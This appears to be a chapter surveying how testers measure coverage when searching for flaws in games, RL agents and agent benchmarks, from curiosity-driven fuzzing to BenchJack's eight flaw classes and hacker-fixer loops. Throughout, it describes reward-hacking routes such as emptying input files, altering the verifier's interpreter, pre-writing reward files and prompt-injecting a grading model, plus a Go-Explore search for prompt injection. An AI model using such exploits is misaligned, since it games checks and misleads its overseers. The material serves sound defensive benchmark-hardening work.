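A simple way to make a searcher explore is to reward it for visiting places it has rarely been. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this at the games company Electronic Arts, on a map 500 metres square with walls to climb and elevators to ride. They defined a state as the player's position and counted a position as new if it was more than 5 metres from every earlier one. Reaching a new position earned a reward of about 0.5. The reward shrank with each visit, falling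 to half its initial value after 250 visits and to zero after 500.

The agents also began most attempts at points they had already reached, more often at those with few visits, so they didn't have to repeat a long climb before exploring beyond it. Running in parallel, 320 agents covered 90% of the map's estimated 25,000 reachable points in about 24 hours. Agents that moved at random reached only the easy areas, even though they had the same choice of starting points.

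Visit counts become less useful when there are so many possible states that hardly any occurs twice. Curiosity rewards replace the count with a prediction error. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents CureFuzz, a fuzzer that passes each state through two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output. The second network predicts poorly on states unlike those it has trained on, so a large error suggests that a state is new.

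Go-Explore, an algorithm first used on games, keeps an archive of the states it has found. It picks one it has rarely visited, restores the environment to that state, tries new actions, and adds any state in a new cell to the archive. Aliasing does more damage here than in a coverage report because it changes the search itself. If a promising state shares a cell with an old one, the algorithm doesn't store it and can't return to it.

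### Places, objects and connections in games

Game testers use several abstractions, and each leaves out something different. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) uses three of them on a maze game with doors and buttons. Spatial coverage maps the areas the player explored. Entity coverage is the share of object conditions the agent has observed, such as a certain door being open. Entity-connection coverage is the share of links between buttons and doors that the agent has used.

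Their example level has four buttons and three doors, with five connections between them. Each object has two possible conditions, so entity coverage has 14 items, and the seven objects together have 128 combinations of conditions. If each press flips the connected doors, the buttons' conditions determine the doors' conditions, and only 16 of the 128 combinations can occur. If all the doors also start closed and the player can get to every button, pressing each button once achieves full entity coverage and full connection coverage, but the player has seen only 5 of the 16 combinations. A fault that appears only when two particular buttons are pressed and the others aren't could easily go undetected.

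Ferdous and colleagues compared a single exploring agent with a pair, in which a second agent observed the game and shared what it saw. The pair generally covered more. Coverage fell as the levels grew, from near 100% on most small levels to at most about 55% on large ones. Ferdous and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra coverage revealed any bugs, leaving that to future work.

Other testers write the list of items by hand. *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (2026) measures coverage of a puzzle game as the fraction of 12 listed events that occurred, including pushing a heavy crate and opening a blue gate. An event counts only if the recorded game states show that it happened, so an agent gets no credit for just attempting it. The list consists of things the designer wanted players to do, so it would not include an exploit, although an agent might use one to complete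 a listed event.

### Does wider coverage find more flaws?

He et al. tested CureFuzz on five trained systems, which drive simulated cars, steer aircraft away from collisions, move a team of game characters or make a two-legged robot walk. They looked for starting conditions that led to a crash, meaning a collision or a fall. They ran CureFuzz and two older methods, MDPFuzz and G-Model, for 12 hours on each system and repeated each run five times. The table gives average state coverage, with five bins per variable, and the average number of crashes. For the robot, coverage refers to the types of ground it encountered.

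| System tested | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car trained by reinforcement | 7.3%, 120 crashes | 5.0%, 158 | 8.0%, 295 |
| Aircraft | 5.3%, 183 | 6.7%, 138 | 11%, 268 |
| Car trained by imitation | 6.4%, 86 | 6.7%, 113 | 7.2%, 181 |
| Team of game characters | 0.034%, 52.4 | 0.021%, 185.4 | 0.059%, 85 |
| Walking robot | 0.065%, 126 | 0.011%, 281 | 0.42%, 658 |

The CureFuzz results are mixed evidence that higher coverage leads to finding more crashes. CureFuzz had the highest coverage on all five systems and found the most crashes on four. But between the two older methods, the one with higher coverage found fewer crashes on four of the five systems. On the fifth system, the team of characters, G-Model had the lowest coverage and found more than twice as many crashes as CureFuzz. Most of the crashes G-Model found were near the edges of the permitted area, so concentrating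 on a region where failures were common worked better than spreading out.

The number of bins also affected the results. For the car trained by reinforcement learning, MDPFuzz had higher coverage than G-Model with 5 bins, lower with 10 and slightly higher with 100. He et al. used the same grid to count distinct crashes, treating all crashes in one cell as the same. With 5 bins, CureFuzz and MDPFuzz looked about equally good, with 10.0 and 9.0 distinct crashes, but with 100 bins the counts were 89.4 and 29.8.

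Removing the curiosity component from CureFuzz reduced both coverage and crashes on all five systems, which is the strongest evidence that seeking new states helped. On the robot, coverage fell from 0.42% to 0.24% and crashes from 658 to 367. Full CureFuzz also favours starting points where the system scored badly, so curiosity may not explain all of its lead over the other methods.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports a less favourable result for coverage. SeqDivFuzz, a fuzzer guided mainly by state coverage, was comparatively poor at finding crashes. The paper suggests this is likely because coverage has only a limited correlation with crashes. It adds that fast random testing has an advantage in environments with few variables, because faulty states are easy to find and random testing can try more inputs in the same time.

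*A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2022) recorded line coverage, state coverage and bugs in the same experiment. It used a maze with 400 positions and 25 planted bugs, each at a particular position. It compared seven agents, built from three learning algorithms (A2C, PPO and DQN) in different software packages, and averaged the results over ten runs of 4 million steps.

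All seven agents reached 96% line coverage, but the four that used A2C or PPO visited about 45% of the positions and found 16.9 to 19.0 bugs on average. The three that used DQN visited 9% to 10% of the positions and found 0.3 to 3.2 bugs. Line coverage was already 96% after 10,000 steps, when state coverage ranged from 1.3% to 18.5%. Most of the missing 4% was code that runs when the player reaches the goal, which no agent did.

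Line coverage was useless for telling these agents apart. State coverage was closely related to the number of bugs found, but Nouwou Mindom and colleagues had defined each bug as a place in the maze, so an agent that visited more places was almost bound to find more bugs. Even so, two agents with the same state coverage of 45.5% found 18.9 and 16.9 bugs. If a flaw depends on what the agent does at a place, visiting that place is even weaker evidence that the agent found the flaw.

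### Searching for different ways to score

An exploit earns reward, so a searcher can look for high scores directly instead of trying to go everywhere. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2020) removed the collision surface from one wall of a small map so that players could walk through the wall. The agents spread their visits evenly over the map early in training, but by the end they had concentrated on a near-optimal route through the wall. A scripted agent that followed the designers' navigation map missed the shortcut.

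The weakness of this approach is that agents tend to settle on one or two good solutions. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) found this when testing the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. They trained an attacking player 20 times from different random starts, and every run ended with one of the same two shots.

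Fuchs and colleagues wanted shots that scored often, so they avoided methods that reward wide exploration, which make an agent worse at its original task. Their method, RAID, trains one agent after another. An agent earns nothing for a goal if it takes the same type of shot from within 2 metres of an earlier agent's average position. In ten rounds, RAID found the two original strategies and eight more. When the researchers first showed the results to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had already found.

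RAID still depends on an abstraction, using the type and position of the shot in place of a cell. This caused two problems. First, the initial version of the software stored a strategy only when the agent shot, so it missed the strategies of agents that scored without shooting. Second, one agent shot from two positions, so about a third of its shots lay outside the 2-metre circle around their average, and later agents could still earn rewards for copying those shots. Two series of runs with different random starts also found partly different strategies, so a developer who repairs the goalkeeper can't conclude that an exploit has gone just because a second series doesn't find it.

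Fuchs and colleagues showed that a search can find several exploits without being designed to visit most of the game. They did not compare RAID with an agent trained for wide state coverage, so their study doesn't show which would find more exploits.

### When the state signature changes the result

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, adapted Go-Explore to look for prompt injection in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with access to tools for files, email and the web. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in something the model reads cause it to take a harmful action. The algorithm gives each state a signature, a short code calculated from selected parts of the record, and groups states with the same signature into one cell.

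The model refused most harmful requests, and a refusal leaves little to record. With a traditional signature, 96% of the different requests fell into one cell. Bhatt and colleagues therefore compared a simple signature, made from the names of the tools used, with a detailed one that also included the tools' inputs, their outputs and the recent messages. They ran each for 90 seconds with the same five random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices).

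| Signature | Alerts with each of the five seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | 2, 0, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 |
| Detailed | 16, 0, 1, 4, 2 | 4.6 |

The detailed signature's large apparent advantage comes entirely from the first seed, without which both averages are 1.75. The alerts are also poor evidence of real attacks, since 70% to 90% of alerts across the study's experiments were false.

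Bhatt and colleagues nevertheless recommend the simple signature, because it found six confirmed attacks and the detailed one found none. All six came from a single run that lasted 150 seconds instead of 90, included a filter against injected instructions and made 411 tool calls, while the runs in the table averaged 83 and 91 calls. The experiment shows that aliasing can hide nearly all the variety in a search, but it gives no good reason to prefer either signature. Comparing two abstractions would require many more than five seeds, with the other settings held equal.

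### Exploits that depend on the order of actions

A count of visited cells doesn't record the order in which the search visited them. Suppose the designer of the sorting task tries to protect the input by having the environment save a copy of it the first time the agent opens the file. The verifier compares the output with this copy and returns 0 if there isn't one. An agent can then empty the file, open it so that the environment saves an empty copy, and earn the reward with an empty output. The exploit fails if the agent opens the file before emptying it.

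A tester might record whether the agent has opened the input file and whether it has emptied the file, which gives four cells. In one run, the tester opens the file and then empties it. In another, the tester only empties it. Together the two runs visit all four cells, and an empty output earns no reward in either. The exploit would add nothing to coverage, because it passes only through cells the tester has already visited.

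Order can go unnoticed here because of aliasing, which is when different states look the same under an abstraction. Reinforcement learning usually assumes the Markov property, that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In a full description of the environment, the two orders lead to different states, since the saved copy is empty in one and has four numbers in the other. The tester's abstraction leaves out the copy, so the two states look the same. Including the copy would distinguish them, but the tester would have to suspect that it mattered.

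Sometimes an agent reaches an acceptable final state in a way it shouldn't. In Gordillo and colleagues' game, players were supposed to take an elevator to the top of a platform, but the agents found a corner where they could climb the wall. Players were allowed at the top, so a map of visited points would look the same for both routes. The researchers discovered the climb because they had also stored which points the agents moved between. The agent that copied network addresses from an application's source code, instead of capturing its traffic, is a similar case.

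Testers can count moves between cells, or whole sequences of actions, but the number of possibilities grows even faster than for states. If an agent can take ten different actions once each, there are 1,024 possible sets of completed actions and 3,628,800 orders in which to complete all ten. *AgentAssay* includes a code calculated from the recent conversation in its definition of a state, which preserves some information about the order of actions. Unless the abstraction removes that code, a change of wording creates a new state, so the count can keep rising while the agent repeats the same behavior.

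## Scenario coverage and lists of known flaw types

Scenario coverage counts situations that a tester defines in advance and then sets up, whereas state coverage counts those that a search happened to reach. The tester chooses the parameters that seem likely to matter, divides each one's values into a few groups, and treats every combination of groups as a scenario. Coverage is the fraction of possible scenarios that have been tested.

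For the sorting task, a designer might describe the input list by its length (0, 1 or many), whether it contains duplicates and whether it contains negative numbers. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. An empty list can't contain duplicates or negatives, and a list with one number can't contain duplicates, so only seven can occur:

| Length | Duplicates | Negatives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
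| 0 | no | no | (empty) |
| 1 | no | no | 5 |
| 1 | no | yes | −5 |
| many | no | no | 7, 3, 9 |
| many | no | yes | 7, −3, 9 |
| many | yes | no | 7, 3, 9, 3 |
| many | yes | yes | 7, −3, 9, −3 |

Suppose the designer submits the correctly sorted list in each scenario and the verifier returns 1 every time. Scenario coverage is 100%, and all three exploits still work. The designer could discover the zeros by also submitting wrong numbers in each scenario, but the other two exploits would still work. Emptying the input file depends on who may write to that file, and altering the interpreter depends on which program runs the verifier. Neither is a scenario parameter, so all seven tests used an unaltered input file and the genuine interpreter.

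The empty-list scenario even makes one of these exploits look acceptable. When the list starts empty, the verifier correctly returns 1 for an empty output. An agent that empties the input file leaves the same two empty files, so its result looks like a scenario the designer has already tested.

If the designer added the two missing parameters with two values each, there would be 28 scenarios, and a single well-chosen test would expose each exploit. The designer could easily run 28 tests but would find it hard to think of the parameters.

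### Covering pairs and larger combinations

Each added parameter multiplies the number of possible scenarios, so testers often cover only the combinations of a few parameters at a time. Full t-way coverage requires that, for any t parameters, every possible combination of their values appears in at least one test. Pairwise coverage is the case where t is 2.

With n parameters of v values each, there are C(n, t) × vᵗ such sets of values, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t parameters from n. NIST works this out for five parameters with two values each. They form 10 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, so there are 40 settings to cover. Each test covers 10 of them, which is why a small number of tests can cover them all. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) show this with two operating systems, two processors and two internet protocols, where four tests out of eight possible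 combinations include every pair of values.

In the sorting task, pairwise testing covers the 13 possible pairs of values with six tests instead of seven. It saves far more tests when there are many parameters. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values. Testing every combination would take 10²⁰ tests, but one tool covers all the pairs with 180 tests, and covering every set of four values might take about 20,000 tests.

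When a test set falls short of full coverage, two measures of its coverage can give quite different percentages. Simos, Kleine and colleagues give an example in *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk After Testing*, with four tests on four parameters that each have two values. The tests cover every setting for only two of the six pairs of parameters, so "simple" coverage is 33%. They cover 19 of the 24 two-way settings, so "total" coverage is 79%. They cover 15 of the 32 three-way settings, which is less than half.

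The percentage also depends on how many options the tester lists. Simos and colleagues treated published lists of encryption settings as test sets. A list of 317 combinations from the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority covered 45% of the possible pairs. A much shorter list from the European Union's network security agency covered 86% because it allowed far fewer options.

### How many conditions a fault needs

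Testing pairs or triples is enough only if real faults depend on few parameters, and the available studies suggest that most do. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo cite a review of medical devices recalled because of software defects. In 109 cases the records showed how many conditions were needed to cause the failure. Testing all pairs would have detected 97% of these failures, and the most complex one needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

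Pairwise tests of an experimental planning program for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft found over 80% of the bugs that led to incorrect plans or no plan, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six parameters when the stakes are high. It calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", within reason, but warns that the testing isn't guaranteed to find every defect.

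These studies probably understate how complex faults can be, because they count only failures that people noticed and could trace. The medical review excluded 233 of its 342 recalls for lack of information. A fault that needs eight particular conditions would rarely occur in ordinary use, so few people would have had the chance to report it. That rarity is reassuring for a medical device, but much less so for an environment where training rewards an agent for finding the rare combination and repeating it.

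Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also limit their conclusion to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and whose variables take a small set of values. Many agent environments meet neither condition. The KernelBench exploit that slowed the reference program combined only three features, so it was fairly simple by this measure. But three-way testing would have included that combination only if somebody had listed those features as parameters.

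Branch coverage can sometimes reveal that a parameter is missing. NIST advises testers to measure it alongside combination coverage, because tests that cover all t-way combinations should reach every branch if the tester has described the inputs properly. In the sorting task, the seven correct outputs reach only three of the six branch outcomes, since the verifier never returns 0. This strongly suggests that the output should be a parameter too, with values such as missing, too short and out of order. Adding it raises branch coverage to 100%, so the metric can't reveal anything further, although all three exploits still work.

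### Catalogues of driving scenarios

Developers of automated driving systems have worked on this problem for years. They keep catalogues of scenario types, such as a lane change or another car cutting in, and test many variations of each type in simulation. Someone can always think of another type, such as a kangaroo on the road. Testing even the known types takes a lot of simulation. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019) estimated that validation would need about ten times as many scenarios as developers could simulate.

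The industry's safety standard, ISO 21448, acknowledges that catalogues are incomplete. Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains that the standard divides scenarios into four areas, based on whether they are known and whether they are safe. Developers try to find the unknown unsafe scenarios so that they can deal with them. The standard itself, ISO's *Road vehicles*, has a separate chapter on evaluating unknown scenarios. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the proof must show both that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and that it is sufficiently unlikely to encounter further unsafe ones.

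For the second part, developers need some way to judge what their catalogue leaves out. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to see every type of coupon at least once. The developers sort recorded traffic into scenario types and calculate how often each type occurs. They then add an imaginary unseen type with probability p and scale down the other probabilities so that the total is still 1. Next, they simulate random draws many times to find how many samples are enough to see every type in, say, 99% of the simulations. If they have recorded more samples than this and found no new type, they treat the catalogue as complete for types at least as common as p.

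In one of Hauer and colleagues' examples, an invented highway catalogue has 45 types and 50,000 samples. For a type with probability p = 0.0001, the simulation requires 46,561 samples, so the catalogue has enough. For p = 0.00001 it requires 512,982, so data collection has to continue. The chance of never seeing a type with probability p in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 1% when n is about 4.6/p. For p = 0.0001 that is 46,000 samples, close to the simulation's result.

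Hauer and colleagues conclude that there is a 99% probability that no unseen type this common exists. That seems too strong, because the calculation shows only that the data would very probably have included such a type if it existed. The probability that none exists also depends on how plausible such a type was before anyone collected the data.

The result also requires independent samples from the traffic the system will meet. Hauer and colleagues note that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in the mountains. They also admit that p is difficult to choose in advance. Even a type with p = 0.00001 would occur about ten times a day in a fleet that meets a million scenarios daily. In an agent environment, p can also rise during training if the unseen type is an exploit that earns reward.

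*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to drone footage of traffic on German highways. A neural network sorted three-second scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The table gives the number of samples the test required in each case at 95% certainty.

| Categories | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 |
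|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The network learned its categories from 9,841 scenes. For p = 0.001, the test requires fewer scenes than that with 64 categories, but more than three times as many with 128. The same recordings can therefore count as complete or incomplete depending on the number of categories, and Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable measure for choosing that number.

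They say their result contradicts Hauer and colleagues, who found that the number of types hardly mattered, but the two studies seem to agree more than this suggests. With 128 categories, some known categories have probabilities below 0.001, and most of the simulation's draws go by before those appear again. When the imaginary type is the rarest, as it is for p = 0.00001, the three requirements are almost equal. One of the catalogues that Hauer and colleagues invented had fifteen very rare types and needed 46,007 samples for p = 0.001, while the other three needed about 3,000.

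Regulators have not made approval depend on a finished catalogue of scenarios. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, show that their test environments are credible, and keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment. A session record on GlobalAutoRegs describes the draft as relying more on safety management and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Monitoring can reveal scenarios that nobody thought to test. For agent environments, the closest equivalent is to keep looking for exploits during training, as the developers of Avalon-M1 did.

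### BenchJack's eight classes and 30 questions

A list of known flaw types works like a scenario catalogue in which each type of flaw is a parameter with two values, present or absent. A reviewer goes through the list and can report how many items an environment passes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* provides such a list for agent benchmarks, with eight classes of flaw:

| Class | What is wrong | Example |
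|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and verifier share an environment | A file the agent adds changes the test results |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | A public repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Remote code execution | The verifier runs the agent's text as code | An answer written as a Python list can contain commands |
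| Prompt injection of a judge | A language model that grades answers may obey them | The answer tells the judge to mark it correct |
| Weak string matching | The verifier searches for a short text anywhere in the answer | One answer lists every number from 0 to 999, "yes" and "no" |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The verifier checks something easier than the task | A submission that crashes the grader does not count as a failure |
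| Trusting untrusted output | The verifier relies on results the agent can influence | The agent writes the reward file in advance |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task does not require | The agent's workspace can control other containers on the machine |

The accompanying Agent-Eval Checklist turns these classes into 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. The first six groups cover isolation (six questions), handling of the agent's output (four), language-model judges (five), scoring (five), evaluation logic (three) and permissions (five). The last two questions require an adversarial code review and an attack on the whole evaluation process. Many of the questions are concrete, such as one that requires designers to run an agent that gives empty responses and investigate any task on which it scores above zero.

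For the sorting task, the checklist works better than the seven scenarios. A designer who followed it would run the evaluation code outside the agent's container and make test files and evaluation programs read-only, which would protect both the input file and the interpreter. The checklist helps less with the zeros, which are an evaluation logic gap. The agent that gives empty responses would not reveal this gap, because it would produce no output file and correctly receive 0. No item specifically calls for comparing the numbers in the two files, so a reviewer would have to notice the missing comparison during the code review by considering what an agent could do with an output file it controls.

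BenchJack's developers derived the classes from published reports of reward hacking and from an earlier checklist. They looked for the root causes of the incidents, grouped these causes into classes, and checked by hand that the classes covered every incident in their review. This check can't show that the list is complete, because they had built the classes from those same incidents. A better test would have other people sort incidents discovered after the classes were final.

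Even that test would have limits, because some classes are so broad that almost any new exploit would fit. "Evaluation logic gaps" could include nearly every missing check, so finding no incident outside the eight classes may reflect broad definitions more than good knowledge of exploits. The test would also cover only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, often on the same few popular benchmarks. By Hauer and colleagues' reasoning, a 95% chance of detecting a ninth class that accounted for 1% of incidents would require about 300 independent incidents.

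BenchJack's own audit can't settle the matter either. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, but BenchJack was instructed to search for the eight classes one at a time, so it was much more likely to find flaws in those classes than flaws outside them.

The audit shows why the share of checklist items passed is a poor measure of safety. Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were less common than some other kinds, but a single one could expose every task, so a benchmark could pass 29 of the 30 items and still be completely hackable. Checking items one at a time can also miss combinations of flaws, and the eight classes form 28 pairs. In AgentBench, for example, the verifier ran text from the agent as code, and the container had access to the software that controls all containers on the host. The first flaw lets an agent change its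 score, and the two together let it take over the host machine.

A checklist still takes little effort to use and helps prevent known mistakes from recurring. BenchJack built working exploits for all ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task, so well-known mistakes were evidently still common in 2026. Software can check some items, for instance by searching the verifier for Python's eval function, which runs text as code. Such rules work poorly for logic errors, because finding those requires a person or a language model to understand the task. A failed item gives the designer a specific flaw to repair, although BenchJack found new exploits on several benchmarks after the repair.

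### Blind-spot mass

Scenario coverage usually gives every scenario equal weight, whether it occurs every day or once a year. It also counts a scenario as covered after a single test. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a measure that changes both. They define blind-spot mass as the share of deployment that falls in states with fewer than τ samples, where τ is the number of samples the tester considers sufficient:

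B(τ) = the sum of P(x) over all states x with N(x) < τ

Here P(x) is the probability of meeting state x in deployment, and N(x) is how often x appears in the data. Suppose 100 input lists for the sorting task fall into the seven scenarios with counts of 50, 30, 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1. With τ = 5, the last four scenarios have too few samples. If deployment has the same proportions, the blind-spot mass is (4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/100 = 10%.

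Suppose the designer also records whether each list was already in order, and this splits the group of 10 into 6 and 4. The group of 4 is too small, so the blind-spot mass rises to at least 14% with no change in the data. Pal and colleagues observed the same effect in recordings from wearable motion sensors. Defining states by the wearer's activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Blind-spot mass increased each time.

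With still finer states, about 95% of their own sensor data fell in states with fewer than τ = 5 recordings. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions, using the first four digits of the main diagnosis code as the state, and took the agreement as evidence that the problem is general. The match is weak evidence, because they chose both sets of states and used the finest sensor states only for this comparison. The choice of states can move blind-spot mass from zero, when all recordings share one state and there are at least τ of them, to 100%, when every recording is its own state and τ is above 1.

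Pal and colleagues discuss this dependence and note that merging states can only lower the blind-spot mass, so a coarse description gives a lower bound on the value for the true, finer states. This bound applies to the exact blind-spot mass, but their reported results use estimates. They estimate each state's probability by its share of the samples, which gives a state that never appeared a probability of zero. The results therefore leave out unseen states, although the paper also gives a formula for estimating their total probability from the number of states seen exactly once.

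A system can perform well even when its blind-spot mass is high. Pal and colleagues write overall accuracy as the average of accuracy in well-sampled and thinly sampled states, weighted by the share of deployment that falls in each. They call this a ceiling on accuracy, but it limits accuracy only if the system does poorly in the thinly sampled states. With a blind-spot mass of 95%, a system that is right 95% of the time in well-sampled states and 90% of the time in thinly sampled ones is right about 90% of the time overall.

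For exploit searches, the more serious assumption is that the samples are independent draws from deployment. Honest solutions to the sorting task would hardly ever involve an altered interpreter, so data from honest agents would contain almost no examples of that state, even if the designer had thought to record it. If each of the seven scenarios had at least five lists, the estimated blind-spot mass at τ = 5 would be zero, but an agent could still replace the interpreter on its first attempt.

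## Discovery curves and what it means when a search stops finding exploits

A discovery curve plots the total number of distinct flaws a search has found against search effort, such as attempts, hours or money. Unlike the coverage measures described so far, it doesn't need a list of items to divide by, whether lines, cells, scenarios or types of flaw. Most curves rise quickly and then level off (saturation), and testers often take the leveling off as a sign that they can stop.

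A curve can level off because few flaws are left or because the searcher has used up the kinds of attack it can make. In the sorting task, a searcher that only changes the output file would end with a long flat stretch whether the tester counted wrong outputs or exploit routes, even though the other two routes would still be open.

Testers can't tell from the shape of the curve which explanation is right, but they can learn more by running a different searcher on the same environment once the first has stopped. Two studies from 2026 did this with repaired verifiers, and the new searcher often still found exploits.

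### What to count as one find

Before drawing a curve, the tester has to decide what counts as one find. Published totals can differ even when they describe the same attacks. Zhong and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues, two teams with several members in common, both report the blind audit of five benchmarks by three frontier models, mentioned earlier. Both count 3,632 exploit trajectories, each the full record of one successful attack, but they give different numbers of hackable environments. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which describes the dataset, gives a third number.

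| Paper | Tasks audited | Hackable environments | Of these, from SETA | Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset paper, April 2026 | 1,860 | 331 | 241 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June 2026 | 1,968 | 323 | 238 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,860 | 409 | 238 | 47 of 89 |

The totals of 1,968 and 1,860 audited tasks differ because some of the benchmarks overlap. Bercovich and colleagues note that one pair shares 88 tasks and another shares 20. The higher total counts those 108 tasks twice, and the lower total counts them once.

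The papers don't explain why their counts of hackable environments differ. The June and October papers agree on SETA, so the whole difference is in the Terminal-Bench family, where one counts 85 and the other 171. Stricter confirmation could explain part of a gap like this. Bercovich and colleagues made over 40,000 attempts and found 395 candidate tasks with at least one exploit, then attacked the candidates again and confirmed 331. But the October count of 409 is higher than even the 395 candidates, so it can't simply be the same list before confirmation.

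For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the published share of hackable tasks is therefore either about 15% or 53%. Neither figure describes the current version, 2.1. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), that version revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review and has fewer unknown exploits.

The unit also affects how soon a curve flattens. Bercovich and colleagues sorted the 3,632 trajectories into eleven broad categories, such as faking the expected output or replacing system programs. The rarest category, in which the agent presents the exploit as legitimate behavior, has 38 trajectories. If the trajectories arrived in random order, there would be about a 99% chance of seeing all eleven categories within the first 420. A curve of categories would then stay flat for the remaining trajectories, about 3,200, while a curve of hackable tasks could still be rising. Exploit routes would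 be a more useful unit than either, but testers would first need a rule for telling them apart, as the conflicting descriptions of SETA task 1219 showed.

### How the hacker-fixer loop decides to stop

A search can also repair each exploit as it finds it, so that the next find has to be something new. The hacker-fixer loop, which Zhong and colleagues published in June 2026, does this with three language-model agents, called the hacker, the fixer and the solver. For one task, the loop works as follows:

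1. The solver attempts the original task up to four times. If it never succeeds, the researchers leave the task out.
2. The hacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task. It has up to three attempts, and before each new one it receives a summary of the earlier failures.
3. If an attempt succeeds, the fixer studies the record of the attack and edits the verifier to block it. The fixer can also rule that the attempt was a legitimate solution and change nothing.
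4. The solver attempts the repaired task once. If it passes, the repair stays. If it fails, the loop discards the repair, and the fixer tries again with a log of the failure.
5. The hacker attacks the new version. The loop continues for up to ten iterations, but it ends early if all three of the hacker's attempts fail. The task then counts as "robust against the current hacker".

Three failed attempts are weak evidence that no exploit exists. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, all three would fail about half the time. The attempts aren't independent, because the hacker can learn from its failures, but learning helps only with attacks within its ability.

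The October version by Zeng and colleagues is stricter. It starts by moving the verifier to a separate container, and its hacker can always read the verifier's source code. The search ends after three failed attacks only if the loop has already accepted at least one repair and no earlier attempt on the current version earned the reward. The loop runs for at most 15 iterations. A repair must also pass a review by another model and accept a stored collection of honest solutions, as well as a new one. Zeng and colleagues still describe "robust" as a stopping outcome, not a guarantee of security.

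Repairing between attacks matters because a hacker with one easy exploit has no need to look for others. On their Terminal-Bench tasks, Zeng and colleagues compared their full loop with the single round of repair mentioned earlier, which they based on up to 15 successful attacks. Claude Opus 5, reading the source code, could hack 87.3% of the tasks after the single repair and 71.6% after the full loop. The single-repair figure was 78.4% when the repair didn't have to pass the checks that protect honest solutions. Part of the difference may come from effort, since the full loop's model calls cost about six times as much.

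### The weakest searcher stopped first

Zhong and colleagues ran several versions of their loop on KernelBench, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. In some versions the hacker could read the source code, and in some the fixers shared their repairs across tasks, which is useful because the tasks in this part of KernelBench use the same verifier. Afterwards, two stronger models attacked one task blind, with 49 attempts each. An attack succeeded if the verifier accepted the program as correct and reported a speed-up of at least 12 times.

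| Hacker in the loop | When the search stopped | Attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro that succeeded | Attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original verifier) | | 76% | 61% |
| Blind | Iteration 2 | 20% | 61% |
| Blind, with shared repairs | Iteration 5 | 0% | 6% |
| Verifier-aware | Iteration 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Verifier-aware, with shared repairs | Still finding exploits after 14 iterations | 0% | 0% |

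A tester who took early saturation as a sign of robustness would pick the worst verifier in this table. The blind hacker without shared repairs ran out of exploits after two iterations, but the repairs made its verifier no harder for Opus to exploit. The hacker with the most help never ran out of exploits, even though neither outside model could beat the verifier it had attacked by iteration 8.

The zeros need careful interpretation because the researchers generated the outside attacks once and scored the same programs against every version of the verifier. They argue that this makes no difference, since a blind attacker who gets no feedback would submit the same programs anyway. That is reasonable for a single evaluation, but in training the reward itself is feedback, and an agent can keep changing its attack until something works.

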